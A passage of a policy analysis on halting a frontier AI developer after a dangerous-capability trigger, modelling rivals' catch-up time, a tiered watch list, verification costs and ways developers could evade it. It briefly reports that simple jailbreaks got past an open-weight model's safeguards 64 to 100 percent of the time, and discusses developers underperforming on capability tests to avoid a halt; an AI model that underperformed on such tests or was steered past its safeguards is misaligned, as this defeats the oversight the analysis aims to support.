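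The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, measured a longer lag. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the gap look large.

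Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, presumably because developers can aim their training at tests they have seen. Correcting for that would turn a gap of four months into nearly eight, close to CAISI's figure. The paper also cautions that private tests can overstate the gap for Chinese models, because testers often rely on outside hosting companies, which may serve the models badly.

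Even converting points to months can mislead. The average gap in the four-month comparison was 8 points, which the formula converts to nearly seven months. The four-month figure measures catch-up time more directly, because it is how long open-weight developers took to match a closed model's score.

A trigger would presumably test one dangerous skill, and rivals can be further behind on some skills than on others. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief - October 23, 2026*, put the best open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, which measures visual and spatial reasoning. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured cyber gaps of up to 10 months through most of 2025. A good general score doesn't guarantee a good score on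 the dangerous skill. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a real test of how quickly others catch up on a dangerous capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities, was publicly available five months later. In the paper's simulated tests, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke into six recent versions of the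 Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so after an open-weight rival catches up, a halt on the original developer protects very little, however long it lasts.

Catch-up times of zero, four and twelve months cover most of this evidence. Zero describes November's tie between Anthropic and OpenAI. Four months is a typical lead over the next American company, or a low estimate for open-weight models. Twelve months is the top of Amodei's range for the lead over China, and would probably apply only if the rule covered every American developer.

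### A simple model of the delay

The model below is an original sketch, not a published one. Delay here means how many months later the frontier reaches a given level than it would have without a halt. The model has four quantities, all in months:

- *H* is the length of the halt.
- *L* is the catch-up time of the nearest unhalted rival.
- *T* is how long a hidden project needs to pass the frozen frontier.
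- *S* is the set-up time before a worldwide halt begins.

delay from a single-developer halt = the smaller of *H* and *L*

delay from a worldwide halt = the smaller of *H* and *T*, starting *S* months after the trigger

The model assumes that a single-developer halt starts immediately, that everyone advances at the same steady pace, and that nobody speeds up or slows down because of the halt.

Suppose both halts last 24 months. A hidden project with 4,000 H100s would need about 24 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so *T* is also 24. For *S*, 12 months is the low end of the estimates for Plan A's monitoring, and three months is an optimistic guess for governments that simply agree to switch chips off. The table shows how many months of delay each halt has built up.

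| Months since the trigger | One developer, *L* = 0 | One developer, *L* = 4 | One developer, *L* = 12 | Worldwide, *S* = 12 | Worldwide, *S* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| 18 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| 36 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The worldwide halt overtakes the single-developer halt *S* + *L* months after the trigger, where *S* is the number of months needed to set up the worldwide halt and *L* is the number rivals need to catch up. If rivals need four months to catch up, this happens at month 16 if setup takes a year, or at month 7 if it takes three months. If rivals need 12 months, it happens at months 24 and 15 respectively. If rivals are already level, the single-developer halt achieves nothing, and the worldwide halt is ahead from the day it begins.

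A rival won't overtake the halted developer if the halt is shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up. If the rival is four months behind, halting one developer for 100 days gives the full 100 days of delay, starts immediately and costs about a hundredth as much to verify as a worldwide halt. A worldwide halt is worth the extra cost only when it has to last longer than the leader's lead.

The table doesn't show how far the frontier would advance while a worldwide halt was being set up. At the current trend, it would rise by 14 points during a year of preparation. If the next dangerous capability lies within those 14 points, AI would reach it before the halt began.

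Governments could stop A while they prepare the worldwide halt. If rivals took four months to catch up and the worldwide halt took a year to set up, stopping A would hold the frontier for four months, and rivals would then advance it for eight months until the worldwide halt froze it again. If rivals took 12 months to catch up, stopping A would hold the frontier until the worldwide halt began.

The worldwide figures depend heavily on *T*. An evader who gathered 300,000 uncounted H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which would cut *T* to a little over three months. The worldwide halt would then provide less delay than a halt on one developer with a four-month lead. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of the worldwide halt, because a hidden project with one or two percent of the world's chips would struggle to keep advancing after its first success, while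 B and C would continue at full speed. Still, a worldwide halt with an inaccurate chip count could cost billions and give little more protection than the cheaper halt on one developer.

### What rivals can copy or steal

In the model, rivals keep their usual pace when the leader stops, but some of that pace comes from the leader. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or steal algorithms and weights. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill from and worse algorithms and models to steal.

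They don't estimate how much of a rival's progress comes from copying. As an illustration, suppose a rival is seven months behind and copying supplies a quarter of its progress, a share invented for this example. Without anything to copy, it would need 7 ÷ 0.75 months, or a little over nine, to catch up. DW, the German broadcaster, mentions accusations of intellectual property theft in its coverage of China's rapid catch-up, but accusations don't show how large the share is.

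The argument works better for a halt on all American developers than for a halt on one. If only developer A halts, it stops training but keeps selling its existing model. Rivals can keep distilling from that model until they match it, so the catch-up time may not change. After that, A has no newer model for them to copy, but by then developer B is probably ahead of A, and everyone else can copy B's model instead.

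A could withdraw the model, but it would lose much of its business. GLM-5.3 arrived within about five months of Mythos Preview, even though very few people could use Mythos Preview, which suggests that withdrawing a model wouldn't delay rivals for long. GLM-5.3 might have come sooner if Mythos Preview had been on general sale.

Theft is a bigger danger, because a rival that steals A's weights catches up immediately. Normally a stolen model loses value within months as better ones appear. During a worldwide halt it would remain among the best, so thieves would have more reason to steal it and more time to succeed. Either kind of halt therefore needs good security around the model that crossed the trigger.

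The catch-up time can also shorten if A's researchers, or the chips A no longer needs, move to B. Governments can lengthen it by slowing some rivals directly. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports bills to restrain China, including the Chip Security Act.

### Research that piles up during a halt

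If training stopped but research continued, software improvements would accumulate into what Lifland calls a "software overhang". Once training resumed, these improvements would cancel part of the delay.

A second formula, as simplified as the first, gives a sense of the size. If research continues at a fraction *r* of its normal speed and developers can store all of it:

lasting delay = delay from the halt × (1 − *r*)

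If half of normal progress continued through a 12-month halt, the lasting delay would be only six months. The first new model after the halt would be about seven points better than the last one before it, a larger jump than Fable 5.2's. People would still have the full 12 months at the old level to prepare, but less time to get used to each step that followed.

Research that continues during a halt weakens a worldwide halt more than a single-developer one, because every developer is storing up improvements at the same time. If half of research continues, the 24-month halt in the table would leave 12 months of lasting delay, no more than a single-developer halt against a rival 12 months behind. When only A has stopped and the halt outlasts the catch-up time, B and C use their improvements as they find them, so there is less of a burst when the halt ends. Lifland adds that China could steal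 the unused software, or that it could spread to other developers in some other way. Either would shorten *T* for a secret project in a worldwide halt.

An effective ban on research would help. If progress fell to 10 percent of its earlier speed, which is the top of Scher's speculative range for research effort under a ban, a 24-month halt would lose only about two and a half months. But the trigger in the running example is a model that can do AI research by itself, so letting A use it internally could raise *r* well above half.

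Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Under a halt on A, this restriction would keep the new model out of A's own research for most of a year.

### A test ban without the underground tests

Governments have faced this choice between a wide ban that is hard to check and a narrower one that is easy to check. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared from the other side's inspectors,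 rather than a technical calculation.

The talks on a full ban failed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could largely monitor from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, because verifying that ban would have required inspectors.

The treaty ended open-air testing by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and radioactive fallout declined in the following years. Radioactive carbon in the atmosphere, which the tests had nearly doubled, peaked in the mid-1960s and has fallen since. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

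The arms race continued after the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before. They kept developing new warheads this way for nearly three decades. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but that treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had settled on better ways to check it.

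The 1963 test ban reduced fallout even though it allowed underground tests, because the fallout came from the tests it banned. Whether halting one developer, A, would work as well depends on the danger. If A has poor security, or its new model behaves badly in ways that other models don't, stopping A removes the problem even though its competitors B and C continue. If the danger is the capability itself, B and C will reach it a few months later, just as weapons development continued through underground tests.

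Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for a complete test ban. They did much of this work before governments were ready to agree. A similar effort on AI could shorten the set-up time, *S*, though Daley warns that it can't take decades. But the partial treaty may also have weakened the case for a full one, because fallout had alarmed the public most. The treaty banning all tests wasn't ready for signature until 1996. A halt on one company could similarly ease the pressure on governments while the companies that are still training close the gap.

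## Adding a watch list of developers close to the trigger

While Developer A is halted, B and C can keep closing the gap, but a verifier could at least monitor their progress. A tiered halt would set requirements according to how close each developer is to the trigger. The developer that crossed it stops training and accepts full monitoring. Its near rivals go on a watch list and keep training, but show the verifier much more of their work. Everyone else with a large stock of AI chips only reports what they hold.

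The watch list makes each rival's own halt start on time, but doesn't itself slow anyone down. Without it, B might pass the test in July and tell nobody until it released the model in October, and the verifier would then need weeks to find out which chips B uses. With it, the verifier would learn of the pass within days and would already know which chips B uses. If every near rival stops at the same level, the frontier stays there until a developer outside the scheme goes past it. The length of the delay then depends much more on how many rivals the scheme reaches than on A's lead over B.

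### Deciding who is listed

Compute is the easiest measure to apply, because outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed. But a list based on compute would include companies that use their chips for advertising and leave out efficient developers. Rahman cites an estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A company whose largest training run was that size would fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although GPT-5 set a record on Epoch AI's index when it came out. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

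A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful each year as algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledges this problem and recommends using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A score on the trigger test is a better guide, since it measures the capability that the halt is about. But a pass leads to a halt, so every developer has a reason to do badly. A developer could submit an early version of its model, or leave out the software tools that help the model most. The verifier should therefore run the test itself, and investigate any model that does much worse than its general ability would suggest. Lifland and colleagues propose measuring progress with a general index that includes some private benchmarks, because developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen.

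The estimated number of months a developer is behind the leader is the easiest measure to explain to a minister, but it depends on the size of the gap and how fast the developer is closing it, both of which are uncertain. It also relies mostly on released models. By this measure, OpenAI looked four months behind Anthropic on November 9, but it caught up within days.

The three measures work better together. Compute can decide who has to take the test, the score can decide who goes on the list, and the months can decide how far below the pass mark the list should begin. That distance has to cover everything a fast developer might gain before the verifier is ready:

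listing margin = fastest likely gain per month × (months between tests + months to set up monitoring) + test error

Suppose the test has a pass mark of 80 out of 100, and leading developers usually gain two points a month, though one might double that pace to four. (All the scores in this section are invented.) If the verifier tests unlisted developers every two months, needs half a month to set up monitoring and allows two points for error, the margin is 4 × 2.5 + 2, or 12 points. A score of 68 would put a developer on the list. At the usual pace, it would take that developer about six months to reach the pass mark.

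### What listed developers owe

A listed developer would have four duties:

1. It discloses how it uses its compute every two weeks, and auditors check the disclosure against its job logs.
2. It gives 30 days' notice of any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, including the planned size, the sites, the number of chips and the model it starts from.
3. It lets the verifier test the model every month during training.
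4. It preserves its job logs, code and intermediate weights, so that the verifier can later reconstruct what happened.

Preserving the weights is fairly cheap. A model with 6 trillion parameters takes up about 6 terabytes at one byte each, so saving a copy every two weeks would use 156 terabytes a year, which fits on eight large hard drives. Because the drives would be a target for theft, they should stay encrypted on the developer's premises, while the verifier keeps only fingerprints of the files.

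A stricter list could also slow its members down. For American companies in general, Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety research share, with limited exceptions, so auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was safety research.

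Any fixed trigger gives developers a reason to stop just below it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* by felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on a company's research compute with a progressive tax below the cap, so the cost rises gradually as the company grows. Developers on a watch list could similarly be tested more often as their scores rise.

### Moving up a tier

The verifier has to act faster as a developer gets closer to the trigger. If it took two months to confirm that B had passed the trigger, B would gain another four points in the meantime. So training should stop provisionally before the full investigation begins.

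| Step | What causes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Onto the watch list | A score of 68, or a refusal to take the test | Monitoring in place within two weeks |
| Provisional hold | A score of 78, a missed test or a large run without notice | Training stops within 24 hours |
| Halt | A confirmed score of 80, or a refusal to allow the confirming test | Verdict within two weeks of the hold |

The hold begins two points before the trigger because a developer gains about that much between monthly tests. If the verifier misses its deadline, the hold should lapse. Otherwise, a slow verifier could halt a developer without justifying the hold.

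Developers will rarely leave the list, because the trigger stays at the same level while everyone improves. A developer would have to give up frontier training to come off it. In time the list will include companies that are not considered frontier developers today.

### The tiers that laws already use

California's SB 53 has two tiers, set by thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the duties apply only to developers above both thresholds, counting their affiliates' revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would be exempt from most of the duties.

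An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits to answer the bill's opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. A state department now recommends changes once a year and the legislature decides whether to make them, which is far too slow for a list that has to change within two weeks.

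The EU classifies models rather than companies, mainly by whether they took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, also lets the European Commission designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Whoever keeps the watch list needs a similar power to add a developer that becomes dangerous with little compute.

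The Commission is supposed to amend the threshold as technology changes. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July.

Both laws are based on the size of a model or company, while a watch list has to be based on how close a developer is to a particular danger. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, came a little closer to this. As Rahman notes, it required developers to report most training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

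A watch list should probably cover companies rather than individual models, as California's law does, because a model still in training has no name or release date, and its developer can split it into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws in general should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Dean and Larsen also focus on companies. Their disclosures account for all the compute a company uses, and an appendix discusses how pacing could apply to frontier AI companies alone.

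The rule for listing developers should be public, because a developer can't prepare for a threshold it has never seen. In August 2026 the White House talked to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others about its plans for vetting frontier models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy. The developers' scores are better kept confidential, because a public ranking would show thieves whose weights are worth stealing.

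A modest watch list is more likely to become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice passed. Companies already keep job logs, and some already let outsiders test their models before release. Letting the verifier test models during training would be a bigger step for most of them.

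### Five developers in three countries

In this invented example, any organization with more than 6,000 H100-equivalents must report its holdings. An organization with more than 12,000 must also take the trigger test every two months, unless it declares that it trains no large models. At the faster chip speed, 12,000 H100-equivalents are enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

| Developer | Country | H100-equivalents | Sites | Score in March | Months from a pass | Tier |
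|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 376,000 | 20 | 81 | Passed | Halted |
| B | X | 300,000 | 16 | 72 | 4 | Watch list |
| C | Y | 150,000 | 10 | 69 | 5.5 | Watch list |
| D | Y | 60,000 | 5 | 58 | 11 | Reports and takes tests |
| E | Z | 9,000 | 1 | Not tested | Unknown | Reports only |

A passes on March 10, and B goes on the list the same day. Within two weeks B has handed over its list of chips and six months of job logs. Its first filing describes a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, due to start on April 1 and to use about 87,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days.

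In May the job logs show another 20,000 chips running reinforcement learning on a copy of the same model. B had left them out of its notice because a different team was in charge of them. The verifier counts them as part of the run and starts testing the copy too.

The half-trained model scores below B's existing one in April and May, which is normal. On June 10 it scores 77, so the verifier brings the next test forward by two weeks. On June 24 it scores 78, and B stops the run on its 85th day. The verifier then repeats the test with better tools and more attempts at each task. The same weights score 81, and on July 6 the hold becomes a halt. If the second test had cleared the model, the 12-day hold would have cost B about $50 million for the 87,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, or less if B had used them to serve customers.

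The verifier can begin full monitoring of B the next day because it already knows B's 16 sites and has checked three months of disclosures. The table compares the workload with that of monitoring only one developer and that of monitoring the whole world. The verifier visits fully monitored sites every month and listed developers' sites every quarter. The worldwide row uses the low case from the earlier budget.

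| Design | Sites fully monitored | Sites lightly monitored | Site visits a year | Scheduled capability tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on A alone | 20 | 0 | 240 | None |
| Tiered halt in March | 20 | 26 | 344 | 30 |
| Tiered halt after B stops | 36 | 10 | 472 | 18 |
| Worldwide halt | 500 | 0 | 6,000 | None |

At ten inspector-days a visit and $15,000 a day, the watch list's 104 extra visits cost about $16 million a year, plus the cost of the tests. Even after B stops, the tiered halt needs less than 8 percent of the worldwide halt's visits. These figures exclude searches for undeclared sites.

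In return, the frontier could stay where it is for much longer. A halt that bound only A would hold it for four months, until B passed it. If B stops too, C would be the next to pass it, in late August, followed by D in February. D's score reaches 70 in September, which puts it on the list five months before it would pass the frontier. But C and D are in Country Y, so holding the frontier past late August depends on that country's government, which has no duty to take part.

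### How developers could get past the list

E could be the first developer to undermine the plan. It has too few chips to take the test, but the number it needs to reach a given capability is falling. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given capability as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and a third as much next year, E could then reach it in about 107 days with its 9,000 H100-equivalents.

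According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a developer with little compute can compete by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods gives it a chance to overtake the leaders. Copying could still bring E to the trigger, months after A reached that level.

The best fix is to lower the testing floor as training gets cheaper, from 12,000 H100-equivalents to 4,000 after a year and about 1,300 after two. Cloud providers could also report any customer whose use suddenly grows, and A could report customers who collect its model's answers in bulk. A small company that makes a breakthrough, tells nobody and releases nothing would still escape notice, at least until an employee spoke up.

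B might also move work to a company that isn't on the list. *California SB 53* (2025) counts affiliates, but only if one company controls the other or the same person controls both. A start-up that trains a model for B under contract is not an affiliate. The list should therefore cover anyone who trains a model that a listed developer has a right to use. Dean and Larsen also recommend that disclosures state that the company isn't doing such work on outside compute, so that an executive who hides a partner has to make a false statement. But B's researchers could still describe their methods to friends at the start-up without any contract.

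A state project is harder to deal with, because a government can gather chips from many owners who each looked harmless. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. If nine American companies split the American total equally, each would have about as much as the pooled Chinese project. Chinese companies owned just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a million could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about a month.

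The verifier could treat all the chips that one government can command as belonging to a single developer, and watch for large transfers between their owners. That might reveal a foreign project, but the verifier's own government could exempt its own project. A domestic watch list can't prevent this, because the agency that keeps the list would have to accuse the government it works for.

A rival could also pass the trigger between tests. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts that oversight through quarterly reports can keep up with AI development in 2027. If automated AI research raised the pace to eight points a month, a developer could go from 68 to a pass in six weeks. Tests should therefore be scheduled by compute spent as well as by date. Testing after every 25 percent increase in a run's total compute would mean about 15 tests between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leicht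 also discusses speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Such a limit could require a listed developer to wait for the next test before using a much better model in its own research.

More frequent tests during training won't catch every gain. Better tools or instructions can raise a finished model's score without any training, as the second test of B's model showed. A developer could find such an improvement at any time, so the verifier would have to retest old models whenever their tools changed.

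Finally, C could refuse to be listed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count (2025)* notes that neither EU nor US rules would apply to a model trained and offered only in another jurisdiction, such as China. If C sells abroad, governments have some leverage. The EU can now restrict a model's access to its market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and the United States can withhold chips.

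Country X could also test C's public models without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, and assume that C's unreleased models are several months ahead. To learn more, it would need its intelligence agencies. IFP wants American agencies to collect more intelligence on foreign AI developers and to develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates methods that one country can use alone from those that need both countries to take part.

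The offer most likely to change C's mind is probably a reciprocal one, in which Country Y sees the same records about A and B that Country X sees about C. Amodei mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small start. The two governments could also use it to announce that a developer had passed the trigger. A watch list can't stop C if it has domestic chips and customers and a government that wants it to continue.

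### From a watch list to a worldwide count

The least demanding tier may be the most useful if governments later want a worldwide halt, because its reports come from everyone with a large stock of chips, including cloud companies that train no frontier models. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 15.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the earlier table. If those seven companies reported, 78 percent of the stock would already be recorded when the first worldwide count began. Reports from Chinese companies would raise the share to about 83 percent.

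The reports have to contain the right details from the start. A total of "200,000 H100-equivalents" is enough to decide who takes the test, but a worldwide inventory needs each chip's serial number, model and address. Owners can record these much more easily when they install a machine than they can later. The reports would also be more believable than a count that began during treaty talks, because owners would have filed many of them before they had any reason to hide chips from a treaty.

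Other parts of the list would carry over too. Auditors would have practiced on companies that were still allowed to train, when mistakes did less harm. Dean and Larsen expect later regulation to be faster to write and more workable if companies have already built and tested a disclosure process. If this preparation cut the set-up time for a worldwide halt from 12 months to six, and rivals needed four months to catch up with A, the frontier would advance for two months instead of eight before the wider halt began.

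Governments could agree in advance on when to widen the halt. A sensible rule would widen it when a third developer passes the test, or as soon as any developer outside the watch list does. A third pass would show that the capability was becoming common, and a pass by an unlisted developer would show that the list was incomplete. In the example, C's pass in late August would start the worldwide halt, about five and a half months after A's. Country Y would have to agree to that rule in March, while its own developers were still behind and had the most to gain from waiting.
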